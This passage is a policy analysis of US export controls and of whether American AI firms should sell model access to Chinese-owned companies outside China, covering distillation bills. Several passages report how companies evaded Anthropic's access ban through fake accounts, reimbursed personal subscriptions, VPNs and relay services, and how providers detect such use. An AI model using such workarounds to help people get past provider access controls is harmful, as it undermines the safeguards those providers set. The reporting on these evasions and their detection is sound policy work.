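A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. According to Stan, the stated reason is that these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up elsewhere. The Commerce Department also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or Entity List designations.

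Companies with an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports. Google could therefore equip its own data centre in Singapore without one of these licences, while a Singaporean competitor would need one. The rule thus favours companies with an American ultimate parent as well as restricting those with a Chinese one.

As Morrison Foerster describes it, the exemption covers only the country licence. Section 744.24 would still apply if Google planned to rent more than 12 million TPP in that data centre to Tencent.

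None of this prevents a company in Singapore from using an American model. A Tencent unit there can open an API account without importing any chips.

The same rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. Removing this control changed nothing for the Singapore sales, because BIS had never enforced it and it covered model weights, not the answers models produce. The removal suggests that in November the administration was more concerned about chips than about models.

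### Whether a model's answers count as computing

When a Singapore unit sends a question through an API, chips in a data centre compute the answer. It is at least arguable that the data centre has provided computing "to or for" a company with a Chinese ultimate parent, and that section 744.24 applies.

Whether a licence is required depends partly on where the chips are. The requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If OpenAI buys chips in the United States, installs them in Texas and answers Tencent's questions from there, none of these has occurred. Wiley accordingly describes the rule as one on "certain foreign data center activities". The location of the models serving the Singapore units probably made no legal difference in July, but it could now.

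The wording supports two readings when the data centre is abroad. On the broad reading, "for" covers work that a data centre does on a customer's behalf, even if the customer never controls the machines. The exemption for recommendation systems gives this reading some support, because much of such a system's work is running a finished model, and there would be little need to exempt that if the rule covered only training.

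On the narrow reading, a data centre provides computing only when the customer gets the use of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as addressing "remote access" to chips and servers. An API customer has no useful access to either, because it can't load its own software or train its own model from scratch. One aim stated in the rule's text is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, likewise spoke only of chips when praising the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The exemption also fits this reading, because a company that runs its own recommendation system on rented chips has the use of those chips.

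The narrow reading is more convincing, mainly because of how the rule measures computing. A customer who rents chips has a set number of them for a set time, so anyone can add up the chips' TPP. API customers share chips with thousands of others, often in the same second. An operator would have to decide whether to count only the small fraction of capacity that Tencent's requests used or every chip that might have processed them. The two totals could differ by a factor of a thousand, and a rule meant for API sales would presumably specify which to use.

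Wiley also concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote use, including hosted software, but does not entirely overturn it. The old letters may be less helpful than usual in interpreting this rule, though, because Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

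Even on the broad reading, most API customers would fall below the threshold if operators counted only the capacity each one used. For example, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba's fake accounts. If each exchange took a minute, a server with eight H100s handled 50 exchanges at once, and the exchanges were spread evenly over 30 days, they would have used an average of about 107 chips, or a seventh of the threshold. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they suggest that a limit designed for training clusters could leave large-scale distillation unrestricted, even if it covered API sales.

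Fine-tuning and reserved capacity are harder to classify. Some providers will fine-tune a model for a customer by training an adjusted copy on the customer's own data. Some also let large customers reserve capacity that serves nobody else. Reserving capacity in a foreign data centre looks much like renting chips, especially if a customer takes hundreds of them. A Singapore unit that buys either service would be in a less certain position than one with an ordinary API account, so OpenAI and Google have good reason to ask BIS about both before comments close in January.

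### What the parent test would have changed in July

The remote computing rule treats Tencent's Singapore unit like Tencent because the unit's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, regardless of where the unit is registered, who its directors are or which law governs its contracts. This test did not apply to the July sales.

This test covers more companies than the suspended affiliates rule would, because the parent need not be on any government list. A Chinese games studio with no military connections would face the same restriction on rented chips as Alibaba, and Alibaba would still face that restriction even if it won its lawsuit over the 1260H list.

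The weakness is that a company can move its headquarters. A start-up with Chinese founders and engineers might put a Singaporean company at the top of its ownership chain and argue that its ultimate parent is no longer Chinese. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent could hardly make that argument convincingly.

If the same test had applied to API sales in July, OpenAI and Google would have needed a licence for all three customers, however good their monitoring was. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the US government and American AI companies were clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Its headline referred to access to "chips and tokens", tokens being the small pieces of text by which providers measure and bill model use. Federal law now applies the parent test to chips, but each company still decides whether to apply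 it to tokens. Anthropic does, while OpenAI and Google do not.

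## The case for selling to Chinese-owned firms outside China

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the parent test, but OpenAI and Google have chosen not to. Their published reasons are a few sentences each and depend on unstated assumptions. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to Chinese companies, including some in mainland China, and reporting on those sales gives the best figures for how much such customers are worth.

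### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI says that nationality alone should not decide access, so it can still weigh a customer's Chinese ownership alongside other factors. It already blocks mainland China and chooses which Chinese-owned companies to serve elsewhere.

A good argument for this position is that companies with Chinese owners vary widely. Tencent owns Riot Games, the Los Angeles studio behind *League of Legends*, and the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of Volvo Cars in Sweden. A strict test based on the parent company would treat a programmer at either company like one at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen. OpenAI would rather consider whether it can apply its safeguards and watch for abuse. A Swedish carmaker that wants help with its service manuals poses little risk.

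The argument is weaker for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, the companies in the July story, because they all train models that compete with OpenAI's. That is a reason for caution regardless of nationality. OpenAI could refuse every developer of rival models, American or Chinese, without contradicting its statement. Instead, it relies on monitoring to catch customers who break its ban on distillation.

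OpenAI also says it prefers the world to use AI shaped by democratic values. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes "democratic AI" as "shaped by democratic principles, governed by common-sense rules" and designed to help people while protecting them from harm. The argument for these sales on that basis is that a company refused an American model will use a Chinese one.

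Lazada, an online shopping company that Alibaba owns and runs from Singapore, has customers across Southeast Asia. If it wanted a shopping assistant and could not buy GPT, it could use Alibaba's own model, Qwen, at little cost. Its customers in Vietnam would then be talking to a Chinese model, and Chinese models often avoid subjects that Beijing censors. An American model would not come with those restrictions, though Lazada could add its own by instructing the model to avoid certain topics or by filtering its answers. The sale would therefore give OpenAI some influence over what those customers read, but Alibaba would have final control.

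The preference for democratic AI supports selling to a Chinese-owned car factory in Thailand more than selling to Alibaba. The factory will probably use either an American model or a Chinese one. Alibaba can use GPT and continue developing Qwen, so selling to it may do little to reduce the use of Chinese models.

### Google's reasons

Google's case depends more on enforcing its ban on distillation, which it can do by disabling accounts. Google has described at least one case in which its systems detected an attempt to copy its Gemini model's reasoning while the attempt was still under way. According to Android Authority, which reported the case, the attempt involved more than 100,000 prompts.

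Google's remark about the weakness of geographic limits, which some reports treated as an embarrassing admission, is also an argument for selling. If someone in Hangzhou who is determined to copy Gemini can reach it through a false account regardless of Google's policy, refusing Alibaba's Singapore unit mainly affects the people there who were willing to give their real names. OpenAI has had the same problem. The accounts it banned for the influence operations it described in June probably originated in China, despite its block on access from there.

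### The assumptions behind the case

Both companies assume that a known customer is easier to monitor than a hidden one. If a Baidu unit in Singapore buys access to Gemini for a customer-service tool, for example, Google has a company name, a contract, a payment record and a rough idea of what the traffic should look like. Google would have an obvious reason to ask questions if the account started sending 200,000 mathematics problems a night and asking for worked solutions. If 5,000 accounts under invented names sent 40 problems each instead, Google would first have to work out that the accounts were connected.

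This is a real advantage only when the customer does the copying through its open account. A company could buy access openly for customer service and use false accounts to collect training data. Anthropic refuses to serve Alibaba and still accuses it of reaching Claude through fake accounts, while OpenAI had to suspend Alibaba-affiliated users even though it had accepted Alibaba's Singapore unit as a customer. Neither policy prevented the suspected copying, so these cases are poor evidence for choosing between them.

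The sellers also assume that disabling an account hurts the customer, which is less true when the customer has another supplier. Tencent has bought OpenAI's services through a Singapore unit, and it also buys AI models from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's. If OpenAI closed the Singapore account, Tencent could probably get much the same models from Microsoft.

The case for these sales is much stronger if the buyers mostly serve people outside China. Tencent is one of the Chinese companies that have deepened their investment in Singapore (Ang 2026, *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*). If its office there uses OpenAI's or Google's models to translate games for Indonesian players, a ban would hurt Tencent's foreign business more than its AI research.

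A unit that serves foreign users could still copy the provider's model. It might buy a million answers to Indonesian customers' questions, use every one for its stated purpose, and also save them to train its parent's next model. The provider would see only ordinary customer-service traffic.

### Microsoft's sales to Chinese companies

Microsoft sells AI models through Azure, its cloud service. In June 2026 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, a Bloomberg report by Ford and Hawkins based largely on unnamed people familiar with the business. ByteDance had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and mostly used OpenAI's models. The total includes ordinary cloud services, and nobody has published how much ByteDance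 spends on models alone.

Tencent, the payments company Ant Group and the delivery company Meituan are also significant buyers of AI models on Azure. All four companies train their own models.

The business has grown very quickly. In March 2024 TikTok was paying Microsoft almost $20 million a month for OpenAI's models, according to a Verge article that techyes reproduces. That was nearly a quarter of Microsoft's cloud AI revenue. In July 2025, Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told a sales meeting that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than in any other sales territory. AI revenue there had roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, after rising 400 per cent the year before. Taken literally, those figures mean a fifteenfold increase in two years, so the revenue must have started from a small base.

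Althoff was proud of this growth. He told staff that the world's best AI came from the west coast of the United States and the east coast of China, and that "the one company bringing those two places together is Microsoft".

These sales are still small for a company of Microsoft's size. Brad Smith, its president, told Congress that China accounted for about 1.5 per cent of its revenue in 2024. Microsoft took in roughly $282 billion in the year to June 2025, so a customer spending $1 billion a year provides about a third of one per cent of its revenue. Microsoft could afford to lose ByteDance, although the loss would be noticeable in Azure's AI sales.

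A person familiar with Microsoft's thinking told Bloomberg that the company is also in China to keep up with local innovations and serve multinational customers. A German carmaker with an office in Shanghai, for example, may well want the same Microsoft software there as in Stuttgart. But Microsoft could operate in China without selling GPT to ByteDance.

### Microsoft's safeguards

Most of what is publicly known about Microsoft's safeguards comes from unnamed sources in Bloomberg's report, because Microsoft declined to comment. The Next Web's *ByteDance is Microsoft’s biggest AI customer* attributes some of these details to Microsoft, which makes them look more official than they are.

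Microsoft uses automated monitoring to help stop customers from building competing products with its models. In China it sells models only to established companies, not to individual developers. Its agreements with OpenAI also require it to keep OpenAI's models out of its data centres near Beijing and Shanghai, so customers in China reach them over the internet from facilities in other countries, such as Singapore.

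The hosting rule protects the model's weights. Someone who broke into a server in Shanghai might copy an entire model, which would be far worse for OpenAI than any amount of distillation. But the rule doesn't stop customers from saving the answers they receive.

Limiting sales to established companies offers less protection than it appears to, because it excludes individuals, such as a student in Chengdu, but still allows sales to ByteDance, which has the engineers, computing power and commercial motive to train a rival model. According to Ford and Hawkins, Microsoft applies this limit in keeping with local regulations, so it would presumably have to do so anyway.

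OpenAI's case depends on monitoring customers. People familiar with the process told Bloomberg that Microsoft does not monitor customers in China any more closely than others, and ByteDance apparently gets the same automated checks as a US customer. If that is right, Microsoft's practice is a weak example of such monitoring.

### What the buyers use the models for

The buyers have said very little. ByteDance, Meituan and Tencent did not respond to Bloomberg. An Ant Group spokesperson said Ant develops its own models and that its core products do not rely on external ones. Ant could still be buying a lot of GPT access for other purposes, such as helping programmers or testing its own models.

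People familiar with the businesses of ByteDance, Meituan and Tencent told Bloomberg that much of their spending supports expansion outside China. ByteDance told The Verge in 2023 that it used GPT in products for foreign markets and its own model for Doubao, its chatbot in China. These accounts are plausible, since TikTok's audience is almost entirely foreign and Doubao is a success at home without OpenAI's help. They are also the best evidence for the assumption that Chinese-owned customers mainly serve users outside China. But they come from the buyers and from unnamed people, and even if "much" of the spending supports foreign expansion, several hundred million dollars a year could go to other uses.

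### The talks over another $500 million

On 18 November 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* cited two people with knowledge of the situation who said ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more on Azure, primarily to use OpenAI's models. The period the $500 million would cover is not public. If it covered a single year, it would increase ByteDance's spending with Microsoft by about half.

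OpenAI was unhappy about the deal. It had complained to Microsoft in recent months that Chinese companies were distilling its models, according to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI was concerned that the deal could let Chinese AI firms distill its models, according to Bangura's *TikTok owner nears $500 million deal for Microsoft servers* (2026). The Information did not report that ByteDance itself had distilled a model.

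Microsoft's side believes that ByteDance mainly uses OpenAI's models for tasks such as software development, as 吕 (2026) reported in *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Even if that is accurate, it does not really answer OpenAI's concerns, because software development includes writing the code that trains Doubao, and a programmer's exchanges with GPT are good training material for a model that writes code.

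The talks became public two days after BIS released the remote computing rule. They were already advanced by then, so the rule probably didn't prompt them. But it may have made the deal more valuable to ByteDance, because a company that has trouble renting chips abroad to run its own models can still pay to use another company's. Banks had just paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance's use at a data centre in Malaysia. Some of the bankers called the loan dead, according to ChinaTechNews.

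The rule's unclear wording also matters more with a deal this large. On the broad reading, which covers API sales, ByteDance would probably exceed the threshold. Renting one H100 at $2.50 an hour costs about $22,000 a year. If only a tenth of ByteDance's $1 billion paid for chip time at that price, it would cover more than 4,500 H100s, or six times the threshold. The price and the share are illustrative. Microsoft serves these customers from places like Singapore, so it has more reason than most providers to want BIS to clarify the rule.

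Yicai reported on 19 November that the deal was not complete, and that ByteDance had not responded to its questions. Neither company appears to have announced a signing or an end to the talks by early December. Yicai estimated that ByteDance was still spending nearly $1 billion a year under its existing arrangements, slightly less than Bloomberg's figure from June.

### Why OpenAI objects to Microsoft's sales

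OpenAI sells to some Chinese-owned companies and complains when Microsoft does. These positions are compatible because OpenAI attaches conditions to its own sales that it can't apply to Microsoft's.

When Tencent's Singapore unit buys directly from OpenAI, OpenAI decides whether to accept it as a customer, sees its traffic and can close its account. Microsoft does all of this when Tencent buys through Azure. Microsoft has long told Azure customers in its product documentation that OpenAI can't see their prompts. Microsoft also sells to companies in mainland China, which OpenAI won't do.

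The Verge reported in 2023 that ByteDance was "secretly using" OpenAI's technology to develop its own language model. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated, but a few months later TikTok, which ByteDance owns, was paying Microsoft almost $20 million a month for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's only way to punish suspected copying was to close the account, and ByteDance hardly needed it.

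OpenAI cannot simply order Microsoft to stop, because their unusual partnership lets Microsoft set its own policies on selling GPT models in China. The partnership dates from when Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* explains that an earlier agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Since the companies changed their agreement on 27 April 2026, OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud. But Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI can presumably negotiate rules on Chinese customers with newer resellers such as Amazon, but it would need Microsoft's consent to change the old arrangement.

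Ford and Hawkins report that OpenAI has complained privately that Microsoft does too little to prevent distillation, but they could not establish what changes, if any, OpenAI wanted. OpenAI may want Microsoft to keep selling to Chinese customers but monitor them more closely.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to complain as well. A Chinese-owned company that buys GPT from Azure is Microsoft's customer, and OpenAI might prefer to sell to it directly. Copying would also cost Microsoft less than OpenAI. Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake in OpenAI in October 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. If a Chinese rival trained on GPT's answers made OpenAI worth $1 billion less, a stake of that size would lose about $270 million. Microsoft could therefore reasonably accept more risk of copying than OpenAI would for the same revenue.

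### Profit and self-policing

The main objection to all of these sales is that the sellers profit from them and also judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. A sales team that has just won a large customer has little reason to want that customer investigated. Althoff's remarks show that Microsoft treated its growth in China as an achievement, and it reportedly gave its customers there no extra scrutiny during that growth.

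OpenAI and Google have a fairly good answer in principle, because a company whose models are copied loses future sales to the copy and so has its own reasons to catch the customers responsible. In June, for example, OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users when it could have said nothing and kept the revenue. Google can likewise point to its power to disable accounts. Microsoft declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the belief reported by Yicai is about what ByteDance does with the models and doesn't address who should check.

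This answer works best when the harm would fall on the seller. OpenAI has a strong financial reason to stop Alibaba from copying GPT to build a cheaper rival. It has much less reason to worry about a customer that doesn't copy GPT but uses it to write better software for a Chinese state client. Any harm from that would fall on the United States, while OpenAI would keep the revenue.

Outsiders also have no good way to check what the sellers report. The public learned of the June suspension only after the Financial Times approached OpenAI. The company may well have told the government earlier, but customers, competitors and most members of Congress would not have known. The published accounts of these sales mention no independent audit of how any of the three sellers handles its Chinese-owned customers. If their monitoring is as good as they suggest, an audit would help their case considerably.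 Microsoft may have to explain its arrangements first. The House committee on China has requested a bipartisan briefing on the ByteDance talks, and its chairman has accused Microsoft of "playing both sides", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance* (2026).

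## The case for refusing Chinese-owned firms in every country

Anthropic's company policy is already to refuse Chinese-owned customers in every country. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, would go further and have the government keep the most advanced American models from Chinese companies. He and Anthropic have much the same worries, but a law would bind every American seller, not only Anthropic.

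### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic had long barred companies based in China, and in September 2025 it extended the bar to companies owned by Chinese ones. The rule covers companies, "regardless of where they operate", that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. It also applies to owners from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule took effect immediately and covers customers who use Claude through a cloud provider as well as those who buy from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

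The rule plainly bars a wholly owned Tencent unit in Singapore. Read literally, it also bars Riot Games and Volvo Cars. It doesn't bar Epic Games, the American company behind *Fortnite*, because Tencent has only a minority stake. A joint venture split equally between a Chinese and a Singaporean company also escapes, since half is not more than half. (BIS's suspended affiliates rule starts at exactly 50 per cent.)

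Indirect ownership is harder to calculate. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a games studio in Vietnam. Multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company 36 per cent of the studio, which is below the threshold. The US Treasury instead follows the majority at each step when it applies its own 50 per cent test for sanctions, and that method would make the studio Chinese-owned. The reported wording of Anthropic's rule allows either method, but the second better serves the rule's purpose.

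Anthropic's main stated reason was that Chinese-owned customers could use Claude to build applications that "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services". The Decoder reports that Anthropic also argued that the law in countries such as China can compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies, and that these companies could distill Claude to speed up their own AI development.

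### Enforcement in July 2026

The rule did not stop Chinese companies from using Claude. On 2 July 2026, about a week before news of the Singapore sales, the Financial Times described several ways around it, which *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) summarises. Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks that hid their location. Other companies used Claude through foreign subsidiaries' cloud accounts, including on Microsoft's Azure. These practices broke Anthropic's terms, but reportedly no American or Chinese law.

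Anthropic responded by checking more closely for signs such as the time zone set on a user's computer. It is also trying to block "transfer stations", services that relay requests through Claude accounts abroad. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic has also asked the holders of suspicious accounts for identity documents.

The time-zone check is less useful for Singapore than for most places, because Singapore and China keep the same time. A computer usually also records the name of its zone, so a laptop set to Shanghai would still stand out on a Singapore account. But its owner can change the setting in seconds. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that its restrictions are hard to enforce.

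Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reportedly contained undisclosed code that could flag users who were in China or linked to a Chinese AI lab. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called it an experiment from March to stop account abuse, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. After the reports, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code and told them to delete all Claude models, which suggests that Anthropic's own ban had not been working.

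Anthropic told reporters in July that it was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to companies controlled from China, including their subsidiaries in other countries. OpenAI also turns away some Chinese-owned customers, but it decides case by case, while Anthropic applies a fixed ownership test.

### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google and would benefit commercially from a federal ban. Its rivals would lose customers, while it has already given up this revenue and would lose almost nothing more. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly advocated technological sanctions on China. Anthropic is also the source of the most widely quoted figures on Chinese copying, including those on Alibaba's fake accounts. Its factual claims about Chinese customers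 therefore need more checking than a disinterested party's would.

Anthropic adopted the rule at its own expense ten months before the Singapore sales became news. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and conceded that some of the business would go to competitors. If the executive meant $200 million a year, the rule cost about 4 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was then a little over $5 billion. That is a far larger share than Microsoft would lose by dropping ByteDance.

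Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has spent 15 years at international firms in China, told AFP that the rule's immediate commercial effect might be modest because the Chinese groups affected were already choosing local models. Cook also expected the rule to raise the question of whether other sellers should do the same.

### McGuire's case for a legal ban

McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that export controls are still the main tool for slowing China's progress in AI. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that McGuire thinks companies based in China should not get the most advanced models from any country.

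Supporters of this view can point to the rules on chips. A supplier needs a licence to send Tencent's Singapore unit an advanced Nvidia chip, but OpenAI may sell the same unit access to a model trained on many thousands of such chips. If the aim is to hold back Chinese AI, it seems odd to restrict the chips but not access to the models trained on them.

A defender of the sales could reply that a chip's buyer keeps it and can train anything on it for years, whereas OpenAI can end a customer's access the same day. Ending access would stop a customer from using the model to answer shoppers' questions, but it would matter much less to one that is saving the answers as training data, because that customer would keep the answers it had already saved.

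McGuire's proposal covers only the most advanced models, whereas Anthropic refuses to sell Chinese-owned firms even its cheapest. The government would have to decide which models count and keep the list up to date. A licence requirement for giving named models to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent would combine two measures the government has already tried, the June limits on named models and the November rule's test of a company's parent.

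A ban on selling the best models might or might not have stopped the sales in Singapore. The units could still have bought last year's models, and OpenAI and Google have never disclosed which models they sold.

### What the House committees want

In April 2025, well before the July story, the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of training on data "unlawfully obtained" from American AI companies and recommended new limits on exporting AI models to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). Export limits alone would not have covered the Singapore sales, because BIS does not regard the use of a hosted model as an export.

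By November 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, was also objecting to hosted access. On 16 November he welcomed the remote computing rule and said that America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the committee. Two days later, after the news of Microsoft's talks with ByteDance, he said that Microsoft "should not sell AI tools to ByteDance", which he said works hand in hand with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee published that statement with its request for a briefing.

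The statement does not allege that the deal would break any law. It asks Microsoft to do voluntarily what Anthropic does, and it mentions Microsoft's "crucial contracts with the Pentagon", which reads as a reminder that the government is a customer too. It does not distinguish ByteDance in Beijing from its foreign subsidiaries, or distillation from ordinary use. As of early December, neither Microsoft nor the committee appears to have said whether the briefing took place.

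On 20 November the committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had opened the investigation in April with letters to companies, and it also covered how Chinese developers might have distilled American models, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee groups the recommendations under five headings:

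- build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models
- find out which models American organisations are running
- share information about threats and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit extraction
- set durable rules and work with allies

The report's section on extraction is about a page long, and its section on sharing threat information is about five. No heading mentions ordinary sales to Chinese-owned customers. The committees blame extraction from American models for much of China's apparent progress, but they focus mainly on Chinese models coming into the United States. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

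The first recommendation is in tension with refusing Chinese-owned firms. The two chairmen want a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt. If anyone can download these models, so can Alibaba, and no one could then cut off its access. The two policies are compatible if the published models are clearly weaker than the best private ones, which is roughly the line McGuire draws. But the committees also say that American businesses choose Chinese models because they perform nearly as well as the best, so a weaker American model would not win those businesses back.

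### The bills on distillation

None of the bills before Congress would directly forbid sales like those in Singapore. The two most developed bills would punish companies that copy American models without permission.

Bill Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April 2026. The Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (the BLADE Act) followed on 5 August, with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Both bills would require the government to identify, within 180 days, who has carried out "model extraction attacks", and then to publish a list of the attackers.

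The bills define an attack as extracting a model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The customer must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid this use. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of requests or their timing relative to a rival model's release. Training that complies with the provider's terms is not an attack.

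Both bills apply to Singapore units because they cover foreign companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. They differ mainly in how much discretion they give officials.

| | House bill, as introduced | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for the assessment | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies decides by majority vote | BIS must add every attacker identified |
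| Attacks that count for the Entity List | Only those after the first assessment | Earlier ones as well |
| Sanctions that freeze assets and bar transactions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them, but may grant waivers in the national interest |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The vote was 43 to 0, and The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists passage by the full House as still pending. In June Huizenga tried to add similar text to a larger bill by amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026). The act had evidently still not passed by mid-November, when Hansen, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), urged Congress to pass it.

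The Senate referred the BLADE Act to its Banking Committee on the day the bill was introduced, according to the U.S. Senate record. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, is one of the bill's sponsors, which should help, but there is no sign of a vote by early December. Either text could still be included in the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

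Neither distillation bill would have stopped the July sales. Baidu's unit could have kept buying from Google as long as it followed Google's terms. Alibaba's position would have been less secure because of OpenAI's suspicions about affiliated users. But even if the House bill had become law on the day its sponsors introduced it, the first assessment would not have been due until 12 October 2026, too late to stop the sales.

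The two penalties would also affect model access very differently. The Entity List restricts only exports, so if Alibaba were listed, it could lose American chips and still use GPT. The list has not stopped other Chinese developers from advancing. Zhipu is on it, yet according to the joint House report, the US standards agency found Zhipu's newest model to be the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations.

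Sanctions would end API sales to Alibaba, because they forbid Americans almost all dealings with a sanctioned company and, under the Treasury's ownership test, with its majority-owned subsidiaries. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) describes the bill as authorising these penalties, but the bill's text makes them mandatory unless the President waives them. A President might well prefer to do so, because sanctions would also end most other American business with Alibaba, including that of the many companies that sell to Chinese shoppers through it.

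Supporters present the bills as fixes to chip policy. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the House bill, argues that China gets around the chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. BIS could put a company on the Entity List for distillation without a new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so by mid-October.

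A smaller bipartisan bill from October would have the standards agency write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). It might help OpenAI notice copying sooner, but it would not restrict whom the company sells to. The bill appears not to have had a vote by early December.

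### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act comes closest to what McGuire wants, because it covers access itself, regardless of misconduct. It would let BIS control foreigners' use of controlled items over a network, as it controls the export of those items. That would remove the main obstacle in BIS's letters of 2009 and 2014.

The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it. The remote computing rule is indirect evidence that BIS still lacked this power in November, because it restricts remote use in a roundabout way, by controlling the supply of chips to data centres.

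If the act had been in force in July, OpenAI and Google could still have sold to the Singapore units until BIS wrote a rule on hosted models. BIS would probably also have had to treat the models themselves as controlled items, but in November it removed its only control on private model weights.

### Whether the parent controls the unit

The case for refusing a Singapore unit starts with its parent's power to choose its directors, and Anthropic's point about legal compulsion strengthens it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Officials could therefore give an order to Alibaba in Hangzhou, which could pass it on to its Singapore subsidiary, and a local manager's good faith would offer little protection.

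The best objection is that a majority stake is a poor guide to who runs a company. Volvo has its own engineers and managers in Gothenburg, who are subject to Swedish law and would probably refuse to hand over a supplier's data for Beijing. A Chinese investor with 40 per cent of a start-up and a close friendship with its founder could get far more, yet would fall below Anthropic's threshold.

This counts against using one percentage for every company, but it does little to support selling to the buyers in the July story, whose parents are AI developers. A seller can't easily tell how independent a subsidiary is, but it can apply a fixed threshold using ownership records, at least where the records are good.

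### Whether what the unit learns reaches the parent

Control matters mainly if something useful can travel from Singapore to China, and Ant's use of Claude is the best public evidence that it can. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, Ant employees reached their corporate Claude accounts through the company's intranet, which was connected to its Singapore entity. If that is right, the Singapore entity gave staff elsewhere in the company direct use of the model, so Ant did not need to send saved answers to China.

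The account comes from unnamed people and concerns only one company, Ant, which Anthropic had already barred from using Claude anywhere. Ant therefore had more reason to look for a workaround than a unit that may buy openly for its own work. A permitted unit might also have little worth passing on. If Tencent's Singapore office uses Gemini to translate game menus into Thai, the translations would not help the engineers who train Tencent's models.

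Still, Ant's arrangement needed only a company network, which any group with offices in both Singapore and mainland China has. OpenAI's ban on use from mainland China would forbid the same arrangement, but OpenAI would have to detect it to enforce the ban. A seller that doubts it could detect such use can remove the easiest route to its models from the mainland by refusing to sell to the Singapore unit.

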